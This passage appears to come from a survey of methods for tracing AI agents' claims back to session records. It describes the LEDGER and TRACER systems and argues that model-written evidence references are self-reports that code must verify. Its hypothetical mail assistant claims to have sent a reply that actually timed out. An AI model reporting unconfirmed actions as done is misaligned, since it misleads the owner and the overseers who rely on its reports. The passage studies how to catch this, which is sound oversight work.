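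The records in LEDGER come from the session, but the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues keep the records and links separate, and a reviewer can open the original record behind any link. They demonstrate the system on a data analysis and a coding task. These examples show what a reviewer can trace, but not how often the links are right.

*TRACER* (2026) attaches a record of the evidence to each sentence as the model writes it. The record contains the tool call the sentence relies on, the relevant part of the result, and how that part supports the sentence. The paper reports that training models with these records improved answer accuracy, made answers easier to trace, and reduced unnecessary tool calls.

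Such a record makes the check faster because the harness doesn't have to search for the evidence. But the model writes the reference, so the reference is also a self-report, and code has to open the entry to check it. If the mail assistant attached entry 9.5 to "I sent the 03:00 reply", the harness would find a timeout there with the external effect marked "unknown" and would change the sentence before the owner read it.
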